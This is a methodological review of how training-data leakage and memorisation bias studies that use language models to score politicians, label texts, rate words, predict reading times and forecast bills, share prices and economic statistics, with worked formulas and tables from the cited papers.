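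Obscure politicians are an awkward test because a model that is less likely to have learned their published scores is also less likely to know anything else about them. Attia and Chudziak left out minor parties because a pilot showed that the models' knowledge of them was thin and unreliable. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which rates political actors in regions with little data, tells raters to give a best estimate even for actors they do not know, and to report low confidence in those cases. Such an estimate may reflect only what the model associates with the actor's party or country.

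Letting the model decline may be safer. Attia and Chudziak told their models to decline if they were unsure of a party's platform. Claude Sonnet declined 54% of the placement questions and Mistral Large declined 1%. Of the questions they answered, Claude Sonnet got about 45% right and Mistral Large 17%, although Claude Sonnet may have answered only the easier ones.

A well-publicised senator who took office after the training cutoff would make a better test than an obscure one. The training data might include coverage of the senator's campaign and earlier career but could not include a DW-NOMINATE score. Researchers could record where the model places the senator, then compare that placement with the senator's votes after a year or two. Agreement would rule out recall of the score, though the model might still be repeating what commentators said during the campaign.

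### Using the scores to study the models themselves

Using a model's ideology scores to study political bias in models causes a different problem. Suppose a model gives overly moderate scores to politicians it describes favourably. A researcher who uses those scores to sort politicians into moderates and extremists, and then tests whether the model favours moderates, will find a bias that the scores helped create.

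Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, raise this circularity objection. They had four models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. To find out which ideologies each encyclopedia favoured, they used human experts' ratings of political parties. This removes the circularity from the ideology scores, but every politician receives their party's score, so the study cannot measure how the encyclopedias treat moderates and radicals within the same party. The neutrality ratings still come from models and vary greatly between them. Claude rated 25% of the articles as neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%.

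Recorded votes can provide a score for each legislator without using a language model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to place 42 models on the same scale as 1,327 members of Congress. Scores based on votes are useful for this purpose because they don't depend on reputation, even if they place someone like Sanders too close to the centre.

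## Reproducing published human labels and ratings

Many researchers use a language model to label thousands of speeches or social media posts, as research assistants used to do. To check the model's labels, they usually give it some texts that people have already labeled and count how often the two agree. But the human labels are often public, so the model may have seen them in training.

These leaked answers inflate the validation score but don't enter the final data, because the researcher wants labels for new texts, which have no published answers. By the formula from the first section, a model that recalls a share m of the published labels and codes the rest with accuracy a will score m + (1 − m)a in the validation, which is m(1 − a) higher than its accuracy on new texts. A model that recalls 30% of the labels and codes the rest with 70% accuracy will score 79% in the validation but only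 70% on new texts. If it coded with 95% accuracy, the same amount of recall would add only 1.5 points. Leakage therefore inflates scores most for the inaccurate models that validation is supposed to catch.

Coding errors can easily change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 coding tasks from published social science studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The team judged the models against published human labels, so if any of those labels had leaked into the models' training data, the risk of a wrong conclusion would be higher with new texts. Leaked labels would also undermine the statistical corrections that Ludwig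 and colleagues recommend, which estimate a model's errors from a validation sample.

### A test on more than a thousand labelling tasks

*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) contains the broadest test of this problem. It introduces GABRIEL, a free software package that sends texts to OpenAI's GPT models. (Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did while working on the paper.) The researcher describes an attribute in ordinary language, such as how populist a speech is. The package sends the model the same question about every text and puts the answers in a spreadsheet, usually as ratings from 0 to 100. It can also sort texts into categories or rank them by comparing pairs.

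To test the models' accuracy, the team searched about 317,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, and found 338 with usable human labels. They turned these into 1,141 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about sport. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time on average.

The team then checked whether each model was less accurate on datasets posted after its training cutoff than on those posted before it.

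| Model | Accuracy, earlier datasets | Accuracy, later datasets | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 80.6% | −0.8 (−4.2 to 2.5) |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.7% | 80.4% | +0.6 (−2.7 to 4.0) |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.3% | 78.0% | −1.3 (−5.5 to 2.9) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 78.7% | −1.8 (−5.9 to 2.4) |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 77.5% | +0.7 (−3.8 to 5.1) |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but the test could have missed some recall. GPT-5's confidence interval includes a fall of 4.2 points. Using the formula above with a = 0.806, a fall that large would occur if GPT-5 had recalled m = 0.042/0.194, or about 22%, of the earlier labels. If the earlier and later tasks were equally hard, the test rules out recall as the main source of GPT-5's accuracy, but not a moderate amount of recall.

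The dates are also imperfect, because a dataset may have been online elsewhere for years before someone posted it on Hugging Face, so the later group could contain leaked labels too. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge this, but they checked a sample of the datasets and did not find many with easily accessible earlier copies. The averages could also hide a few bad cases. If ten of the 338 datasets had leaked and accuracy on each was ten points too high, the overall average would rise by only about 0.3 points. A researcher who validates a model on one famous dataset therefore can't rely much on the average to rule out leakage.

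The team's second argument is that small models, which can store fewer facts, do almost as well as large ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, averaged 78.4% on the labelling tasks, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5. Another of the team's tests also supports this argument, although they don't use it that way. They asked the models to rate countries on 21 indicators from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts score political institutions. The prompt gave only a country, a year and a definition of the indicator, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. GPT-5's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5-nano's. The small model thus did much worse than the large one when it had to rely on memory, but only slightly worse on the labelling tasks.

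The democracy ratings themselves are poor evidence that GPT-5 can measure anything, because the experts' scores are public and the prompt contains no evidence about the country. The model could be recalling the scores or repeating what others have written, as GPT-3.5 could have been when it compared senators by name.

Asirvatham and colleagues also changed the evidence to test whether the ratings would change with it. They had GPT write 1,000 Labour campaign speeches that didn't mention the environment, then added pro-environment paragraphs to each. The average rating for support of the environment was 93.5 with these paragraphs and 2.2 without them, while the rating for left-wing views barely changed. Nobody had labelled these speeches before, so the model had no labels to recall. In a harder test, the team had GPT search the web and write a report on local business regulation in each US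 county. They then removed the environmental passages but left in the counties' names. Ratings of the strictness of environmental rules fell by 81%. The remaining 19% could come from passages that the team missed or from what the model knew about the counties.

### Ratings of words

Psychologists who study language use large sets of word ratings, called norms, which average people's judgments of, for example, how concrete or pleasant a word is. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) gave GPT-4 almost the same instructions as the human raters and compared its ratings with six published sets. The correlations ranged from 0.39 for dominance to 0.86 for the similarity of word pairs. GPT-4 matched the average human rating at least as well as a typical human rater did in five of the six comparisons for which Trott had a measure of human agreement.

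GPT-4 could have learned most of these norms in training, but one set, which covers 14,776 words, came out after OpenAI had trained the model. It measures iconicity, or how much a word sounds like what it means, as "slurp" does. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with this set. That is lower than for most of the older sets, but at least as high as the agreement between individual human raters.

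GPT-4 could still have recalled an older, smaller set of iconicity ratings that covered some of the same words, but if it had repeated those, its ratings would have matched them almost perfectly. Its ratings correlated at 0.53 with the older ratings of spoken words and 0.58 with those of written words, slightly below the 0.63 for the new norms on the same type of correlation. Trott also found that whether a word appeared in older datasets did not explain the match with the new norms.

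GPT-4's mistakes on the older sets also suggest that it wasn't reciting all the published ratings. It rated opposites such as "win" and "defeat" as much more similar than people did, which a model reciting every rating would not do. A model that recalled only some of the ratings might still make this mistake.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Trott co-wrote, explains why a good match with published norms may not carry over to other words. In earlier work, Conde and colleagues used a model to rate how concrete German words are, and its ratings correlated above 0.85 with human ratings of several thousand words. They concluded that it makes little sense to collect human ratings for the more than one million German words that nobody has rated. That conclusion holds only if the model is as accurate on the unrated words as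 on the rated ones. The unrated words are probably also rarer, so accuracy could be lower on them even without leakage.

The guide also describes a result that leakage might explain. After further training on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn Spanish words, a model's estimates reached the level of human agreement, even for words outside the 2,000. Similar training helped little for English. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model may already have been better at English, or that its training data may have included the English ratings.

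They advise collecting new human ratings for about 1,000 words and comparing the model's ratings with those. They report that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 raters per word are usually enough, so the check would take 10 to 15 hours of participants' time. That time is worth spending to avoid relying on a million bad ratings.

The new ratings must not have appeared in the model's training data, and a recent publication date doesn't guarantee this. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) reports ratings of how strongly people associate words with each of the senses and with parts of the body. Trott had already used the same ratings in the 2024 study, so a model is more likely to have seen them than the 2026 date suggests.

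### Dictionary senses with corrected answers

Correcting errors in published labels creates a test for recall. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a well-known test in which a model reads a sentence and chooses the right dictionary sense of a word, such as "bank" as a riverside or as an institution. A panel of models picked out suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed these independently. A change needed the support of two of them. The team changed 211 answers and removed 56 items that had no good answer. On the corrected test, the best of 57 models scored 95.6%.

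That score is weak evidence about recall. The test has about 4,900 items, so a model that recited every old answer would be wrong on only the 211 that changed and would score about 95.7%. Detecting recall requires looking at those 211 items separately. If a model gives the old answer on 10% of them, it recalled at most 10%, and perhaps fewer, because it could have made the same mistakes as the original annotators without having seen their answers.

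This limit may not hold for the rest of the test, because models helped choose which items the lexicographers reviewed. If every model on the panel had memorised the same wrong answer, the item would probably have looked unremarkable and kept its old label. The 211 corrections could therefore leave out the errors that models recall best. The 56 removed items could provide another check, because a model that keeps choosing the published answer when the sentence doesn't settle the question may be recalling it.

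In their other experiment, Philippov and colleagues had recent models relabel SemCor, a widely used collection of texts with a dictionary sense marked for each word, and retrained three older systems on the new labels. The systems' scores rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. If the recent models had simply reproduced SemCor's published labels, retraining would have changed nothing, so they must have departed from those labels often enough, and well enough, to raise the scores. They could still have recalled many of the labels they left unchanged.

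### Reading times and leaked text

In research on reading, the suspected leak was in the texts, and the expected damage was different. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it).

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 to 3 bits at 1/8. Several studies had found that surprisal from larger models predicts human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. Leakage was a plausible explanation. Many of the texts in these experiments are available online, and a model that has memorised a passage will assign its words low surprisal even where human readers slow down. Larger models memorise more, so leakage should make their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times.

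In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) first measured how much text had leaked by searching two large training datasets for the passages from five reading experiments. The passages included newspaper editorials and chapters of an Agatha Christie novel. Some short passages from one experiment appeared in full, but most of these occurred fewer than ten times. No passage from the other four experiments appeared in full in both datasets.

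The team then trained three models of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the passages. The larger models still predicted reading times less well in all five experiments. Leakage could not have caused this, because the passages were not in the training data.

Finally, Oh and colleagues deliberately leaked the texts by training the same models further on all the passages, five and then ten times over. The models' surprisal became a worse predictor of reading times, especially for the largest model. Leakage would therefore have exaggerated the disadvantage of larger models, as the critics said, but the disadvantage was there without it. The deliberate leak also gives a rough upper limit on the bias, since the models had seen the passages repeatedly and just before the test.

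A critic who finds leaked material therefore still has to estimate which way it pushes the result, and how far, before dismissing the result. The direction depends on what the researcher is measuring. Leaked labels make a model look better at labeling, whereas leaked passages made these models look worse at predicting human reading times. If Oh and colleagues had been testing whether larger models predict reading times better, the same leak would have biased the result against that claim, so a positive result would have been more convincing.

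The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The search looked only for exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrases. The three models were also tiny by current standards, and the deliberate leak affected the largest of them most. Much larger models could therefore be affected more by the same few copies of a passage.

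## Predicting the fate of bills and the movement of share prices

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past events, because they can check the forecasts immediately. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may include the outcomes. A model that predicts from a headline that a share price will rise may have been trained on the next day's market report. This false appearance of forecasting skill is called lookahead bias. Ludwig and colleagues cite a clear case from Sarkar and Vafa, who gave earnings calls from September to November 2019 to Meta's Llama 2 and asked it what risks lay ahead. More than a quarter of the answers mentioned Covid-19.

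### Ten thousand bills

Ludwig and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether bills in the US Congress had passed. They drew 10,000 bills at random from those introduced between 1973 and 2016. They gave the model each bill's identifier and a short description, and asked whether the House and the Senate were likely to pass it. GPT-4o was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. The team attributes this accuracy to the training data, which probably included the text of the bills.

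The fact that most bills fail is enough to explain GPT-4o's accuracy. Only 7.4% of the sample passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o.

| Chamber | GPT-4o's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Passed bills that GPT-4o identified | Failed bills that it expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 91.2% | 92.6% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
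| Senate | 92.5% | 94.0% | 22.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o's predictions did contain some information about which bills passed. These rates imply that it predicted that about 430 bills would pass the House and was right for 34% of them, compared with the 7.4% of all bills that passed. Recall could explain this, but so could ordinary inference. A bill to adjust the boundary of a national park is less controversial than one to rewrite the tax code. The identifier also normally shows which chamber a bill started in, and a bill is more likely to pass that chamber than the other one.

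Assuming that GPT-4o reported what it recalled, the table also shows that it recalled the outcomes of at most 19.8% of the bills that passed the House. The table gives no such limit for failed bills, because a model that knows nothing about a bill will also usually answer "no".

### Completing a text from its first half

To look for leakage more directly, the team gave GPT-4o each bill's identifier and the first half of its description, and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of the 10,000 descriptions exactly. They then tried 10,000 financial news headlines from 2019, giving the company's name, the date and the first half of each headline. GPT-4o completed 60 of these exactly.

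Some exact completions are stronger evidence than others. One headline reported that the broadcaster Sinclair had completed its purchase of regional sports networks from Disney. A model that knew about the deal could have guessed the ending. Another reported that the investment bank Piper Jaffray had raised its price target for the games company Activision Blizzard to 62. That number would be hard to guess, so GPT-4o had very probably seen the headline or a report of the same news.

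The other completions were also similar to the originals. The team measured similarity using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity between a completed bill description and the original was 0.83, compared with 0.38 for two bills chosen at random. But the gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because a completion naturally stays on the subject of the first half, while two random bills usually concern different subjects. Completions of bills introduced after the training cutoff would be a better benchmark.

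An exact completion shows that the model was trained on the description, but not that it was trained on the bill's outcome. GPT-4o could have learned the description from a list published before any vote. If it was recalling outcomes, it should have identified a larger share of the passed bills among the 344 it could complete than among the rest. The team could check this with the data it already has.

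### Telling the model to ignore later information

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that telling a model to ignore anything that happened after a certain date is an easy remedy but an unreliable one. They repeated the completion tests with an instruction to use only information available up to the bill's introduction or the headline's publication. GPT-4o still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, and the number of headlines it completed exactly rose from 60 to 73.

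These results are weak evidence for that conclusion, because completing the text does not break the instruction. The headline existed on the date in the prompt, and the bill's description probably did too, so a model that followed the instruction could still recite them. The team also reports that GPT-4o predicted the bills' outcomes accurately under the instruction. But always answering "no" is also accurate, so this doesn't show that the model was using later knowledge.

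*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests the instruction to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on an earlier date, using questions where obeying it should change the answer. When the question was directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, three models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. They did so only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, since it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Forecasting share prices is more like the indirect case, because the researcher rarely knows which later events to rule out.

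Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also reports improvements from prompts based on recall, with the largest gains on indirect questions. But these questions have a recognisable pre-event answer, so a model can use its knowledge of the pandemic to work out that the expected answer is 2020. That is different from making a forecast without being influenced by that knowledge.

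In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had been resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the others after all of the cutoffs. The team measured errors with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the two groups of questions are equally difficult, a model that ignored later information should do equally well on both. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in error between the two groups.

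The remaining 52% probably overstates the failure. A model whose knowledge really stopped in January 2023 would find events in 2025 harder to predict than events in early 2024. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data could include the answers, did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so a general difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

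Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Nearly 99% of the reasoning models' written explanations did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues set out when a test on past texts gives the right answer about a model's forecasting ability. The researcher collects some texts, has the model predict an outcome from each and averages the errors. The question is whether that average also holds for all the texts the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, which form the target population. It does if

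E[ Σ Dᵣ × ( q(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / q(tᵣ) − 1 ) × ℓ(Yᵣ, m̂(r)) ] = 0.

Here r is a text in the target population, and Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher collected it and 0 if not. tᵣ records whether the text was in the model's training data, and q(tᵣ) is the probability of that status given what the researcher knows. In the numerator, q(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) is the same probability given also that the researcher collected the text. ℓ(Yᵣ, m̂(r)) is the size of the error when the model predicts m̂(r) and the outcome is Yᵣ. The sum runs over all the texts, and E is the average over the samples that the researcher could have drawn.

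In words, knowing that a text is in the sample must tell us nothing about whether it was in the training data, or at least nothing related to how well the model predicts. Suppose half the texts in the target population were in the training data, but 80% of the texts in the sample were, because researchers and AI developers both collect texts that are easy to find. If the model's average error is 0.1 on texts it has seen and 0.3 on the others, its average error in the population is 0.20. In the sample it is only

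0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

The expression in the condition, averaged per text, equals −0.06, which is exactly the amount by which the sample understates the error.

Ludwig and colleagues compare this with omitted-variable bias. A study that compares the earnings of people with more and less schooling will overstate the benefit of schooling if it leaves out ability, because more able people tend to stay in school longer and earn more. In the forecasting test, the omitted variable is whether a text was in the training data. Like ability, it causes bias only if it is related to both whether the text is in the sample and how easy the text is for the model to predict.

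The team sometimes summarises the condition as no overlap between the training data and the sample. That is stricter than the formula, which allows any amount of overlap if the sample and the target population overlap equally with the training data.

### When the condition holds

The simplest way to meet the condition is to use texts that appeared after the developer published the model's weights. None of them can have been in the training data, so both probabilities are settled in advance. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open models with fixed weights, because a company can update a closed model without announcing it. They cite Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who found that GPT-4o's results for the same prompt changed from month to month. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies this approach to share prices in a preregistered test on news published after its models' release.

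Confidential documents can also meet the condition. A researcher might use case notes that were never public to predict whether judges will release defendants before trial. This works only if the researcher can show that the notes stayed private. Even then, the model's training data may include the outcome from other sources, such as newspaper reports on whether a well-known defendant was released.

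A random sample from a known corpus meets the condition even if the model has memorised much of that corpus. Suppose a researcher has every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020 and wants to predict citation counts from abstracts. If the researcher picks papers at random, a paper's chance of being picked doesn't depend on whether it was in the training data. In the earlier example, the model would have seen half the sampled texts, and the average error would be 0.20, which is correct for that corpus.

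But it would be wrong for future papers. The model will have seen none of them, so its average error will be 0.3 if they are otherwise as predictable as the unseen half of the corpus. Random sampling doesn't fix this, because it only makes the sample resemble the corpus, including the share of texts that the model has already seen. The average also doesn't show whether the model predicted citations from the abstracts or recalled them, since it includes both.

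The team drew the 10,000 bills at random, so 91.2% is a sound estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on bills from 1973 to 2016, regardless of what the model had memorised. Leakage becomes a problem when someone uses that figure to predict GPT-4o's accuracy on next year's bills.

A researcher who has every text in the population does not need to worry about sampling, but Ludwig and colleagues note that having every text supports only descriptive conclusions about those texts.

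### A query with only a company and a date

The condition depends on what was in the training data, which researchers usually don't know. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) presents a test that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. The paper's June 2026 version applies the test to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with a training cutoff of December 2023.

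The team first asked the model to rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. They scored the answers 1, −1 and 0 and used them to predict the next trading day's return. This follows Lopez-Lira and Tang, who used headlines from after their model's cutoff.

In a separate query, the team gave only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of that next trading day. The model had to answer whether the share price went up or down, or say "unknown". From the probabilities of these answers, the team calculated what it calls Lookahead Propensity:

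LAP = P(up) + P(down).

If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.6, "down" 0.1 and "unknown" 0.3, LAP is 0.7. The prompt contains no news, so an informed answer can only come from training.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. But this doesn't show that recall affected the forecast, because the headline said that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of the loan. A reader who didn't know what happened the next day would also have rated the headline as good.

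LAP averaged 0.41 before the cutoff and reached about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the cutoff, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. Gao and colleagues take this drop as evidence that LAP measures memory of outcomes. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but the model might also have learned to answer "unknown" for any date after its training data ends and to guess for earlier ones.

The team therefore checked whether the answers were informative by regressing the next day's return on P(up) − P(down), which runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient was 0.31 percentage points and statistically significant in the half of the sample with higher LAP, and indistinguishable from zero in the other half. The model does recall something, but less than its confidence suggests. Many of its confident answers must have been wrong, because if it always got the direction right, the coefficient would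 be about as large as the average daily price movement, which was more than one percentage point.

### Whether recall affects the forecast

A model may remember what a share price did without using that memory when it rates a headline. Gao and colleagues represent the forecast as

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε,

where μ is the return that the headline justifies expecting and ε is the part of the actual return that nobody could have foreseen. L measures how much the model remembers about that company and day, and γ how strongly it uses such memories. Suppose the headline justifies a forecast of 0.5% and the actual return is 3%, so that ε is 2.5. With γ = 0.4 and complete memory (L = 1), the forecast is 1.5%. With no memory, it is 0.5%.

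The team measures L with LAP and tests whether the headline ratings predict returns better when LAP is high. With controls for company and date, the estimated equation is

return = 0.141 × rating + 0.024 × LAP + 0.162 × (rating × LAP).

The last term is the interaction between the rating and LAP. A rating one step higher predicts a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP is 0 and 0.303 points higher when LAP is 1. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP (0.415) adds 0.067 points to the effect of each rating step, about 32% of the 0.209 points found without LAP in the equation.

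The team also tested forecasts of companies' capital spending two quarters ahead, based on the first 1,000 words of each earnings call. The result was weaker:

| | Share prices | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Observations before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP before the cutoff | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Effect of the model's rating alone, percentage points | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Interaction with LAP (t-statistic) | 0.162 (3.64) | 0.512 (2.01) |
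| Increase in the rating's effect per standard deviation of LAP | 32% | 12% |
| Effect of the rating after the cutoff, percentage points | 0.436 | 0.230 |
| t-statistic of the interaction after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

A t-statistic of 2.01 barely reaches the usual threshold for significance. LAP was above 0.5 for only 2.1% of the capital-spending observations, so the result depends heavily on a few cases.

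Neither interaction was significant after the cutoff, and Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the earlier ones came from memory. The evidence is weak support for that, because LAP was almost exactly zero for every observation after the cutoff. With so little variation, the regression could hardly have detected an interaction, whatever its cause.

The headline ratings predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as before the cutoff. Markets differ from year to year, so this doesn't rule out recall in the earlier period, but it shows that the model can forecast returns without recall.

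### What the test assumes

To treat a positive interaction as evidence of recall, the team assumes that LAP is unrelated to both the return that the headline justifies expecting and the unforeseeable part of the return. The unforeseeable part must average zero and vary by the same amount at every level of LAP. The team also assumes that the model never uses its memories in full (γ is less than 1) and that the forecast's relationship with the outcome does not weaken as LAP rises.

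The assumption of equal variation is doubtful for share prices. LAP was highest in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusually large price movements. The model's rating takes only three values, so "good" may precede a 2% rise in a turbulent month and a 0.5% rise in a calm one. The ratings would then predict larger price movements when LAP was high, even if the model recalled nothing. The team expects the test after the cutoff to help reveal such alternative explanations, but the test can't if LAP no longer varies. It would be better to add the interaction of the ratings with each share's recent volatility and check whether the LAP interaction remains.

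The capital-spending data give another reason for doubt. Tiny differences between P(up) and P(down) still predicted capital spending after the cutoff, when the model could not have known the outcomes, with a t-statistic of 2.98. These differences may reflect the kind of company the model is asked about. The regression for this period controlled only for industry and quarter, while the regression for the period before the cutoff also controlled for each company's usual level of spending.

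The interaction can also miss recall. In the team's model, the slope of the outcome on the forecast at a given level of LAP is

slope = (σ²μ + γ × LAP × σ²ε) / (σ²μ + γ² × LAP² × σ²ε),

where σ²μ is the variance of what the headline justifies expecting and σ²ε the variance of the unforeseeable part. Suppose σ²ε is 100 times σ²μ, which is plausible for daily returns, and γ is 0.5. The slope is then 1 when LAP is 0, 5.5 when LAP is 0.2 and only 2.0 when LAP is 1. It falls because the forecast itself now contains much of the unforeseeable movement, so the forecast no longer understates the outcome as much. If most observations had LAP above 0.2, the interaction could be negative even though the model was relying heavily on recall.

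A null result could therefore mean that the model didn't use its memories, that this assumption failed, that LAP varied too little, or that the sample was too small. The headline may also prompt recall that the date alone did not. Gao and colleagues present their test as one-sided, so a positive interaction is evidence of contamination, but the lack of one doesn't show that the forecasts are uncontaminated. A positive result shows only that γ is above zero, not how large it is.

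Comparing models that have and have not seen later text gives a more direct estimate of how much that text helps. *DatedGPT* (2026), by Gao, Jiang, Yan and two others, rates each year's headlines with a model trained only on text from before that year, then with a version trained on text up to 2024. The estimated effect on returns rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so most of the effect did not depend on later text. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B may benefit more from later text, because they memorise more. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), by He, Lv and colleagues, describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on how much can be predicted without leakage.

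## Recalling official statistics while reading central-bank statements

Official statistics should be among the easiest numbers for a language model to recall, because the US unemployment rate for a given month appears in thousands of texts, while one company's closing share price on a given day may appear in only a handful. This makes lookahead bias a particular risk when economists give models old news reports or central-bank statements and ask what they imply for growth or inflation.

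### Asking for the number

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for the values of economic series from January 1990 to February 2025. In the basic test, the prompt gave only the series name and the date. The model's training data ends in October 2023, so it could not have learned the values for the last 17 months.

| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff | Observations after the cutoff |
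|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 17 |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 17 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points | 17 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points | 6 |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.9% | 292 |

For the 108 months from October 2014 to September 2023, GPT-4o recalled the first published figure for US payrolls, the monthly change in the number of jobs, with an average error of 0.00%. Its average error over the whole period since 1990 was 66%, so it had apparently learned the recent figures exactly and many of the older ones badly or not at all.

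A model can make a small error without recalling the answer. When the prompt included the S&P 500's level on the previous two days, repeating the latest level would have been about right, so the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%). The direction of the change is better evidence of recall, since GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after.

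GPT-4o's recall also depended on the form of the question. When asked for the S&P 500's monthly return instead of its level, it was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points before the cutoff and 3.2 after, so it evidently did not calculate the return from the index levels it could recall. But it got the direction right in 85% of the months before the cutoff, so it had retained some information about them. A researcher who asked only for the size of the return would have missed this.

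### First releases and revisions

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks and revise it for years. Comparing a model's estimate with the first and revised figures can help show where it came from. If the model is reading a statement issued before the revision and its estimate is closer to the revised figure, it may be drawing on later text. This evidence is not conclusive, because a good analyst using other data from the time might also get closer to the truth than the first estimate did. The comparison also works only for quarters in which the two figures differ.

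Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, used this difference to study the memory of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. They asked it for the first release and the fully revised value of US GDP growth in each quarter, and averaged ten answers to each question. Then they worked out which weighted average of the two published figures came closest to the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

| What the prompt asked for | Weight on the first release | Weight on the revised figure |
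|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised value | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Suppose the agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%. By these weights, the model would answer about 2.3% when asked for the first release and 2.6% when asked for the revised value, though the agency published neither number. Crane and colleagues suggest that much of the training text discusses GDP without specifying which version.

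Share prices may contain a similar mixture, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues do not mention it. GPT-4o's average error for month-end prices was 0.4% for Meta and 36% for Apple, and its Apple prices were usually too low. The team suggests that older data is more diluted in the training text. But Apple has split its shares several times, and websites often divide old prices to adjust for splits, while Meta had not split its shares in this period. If the team compared the answers with prices as originally traded, some of the "errors" could be correctly recalled adjusted prices. Supplying the previous two months' prices, which would indicate whether to give original or adjusted prices, cut the Apple error to 6%.

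Sonnet 3.5 recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP. For the 2010s, its root-mean-square error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 1.07 points for revised GDP growth. The GDP error is much larger than GPT-4o's 0.15 points, a difference Crane and colleagues attribute to the model or the prompt. The choice of measure may also matter, because they used annualized quarterly growth, which swings far more than the full-year growth that Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe in one of their GDP tests.

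The model's errors also showed signs of information from the following quarter. Crane and colleagues told the model not to use any later data, then checked whether its estimate for one quarter was related to the next quarter's growth surprise, the gap between actual growth and professional forecasters' expectations. In the data since 1990, with current and past growth held constant, each extra point of surprise growth was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the quarter before. The relationship disappeared without these controls, and also in the full sample from 1960. The team calls the evidence preliminary.

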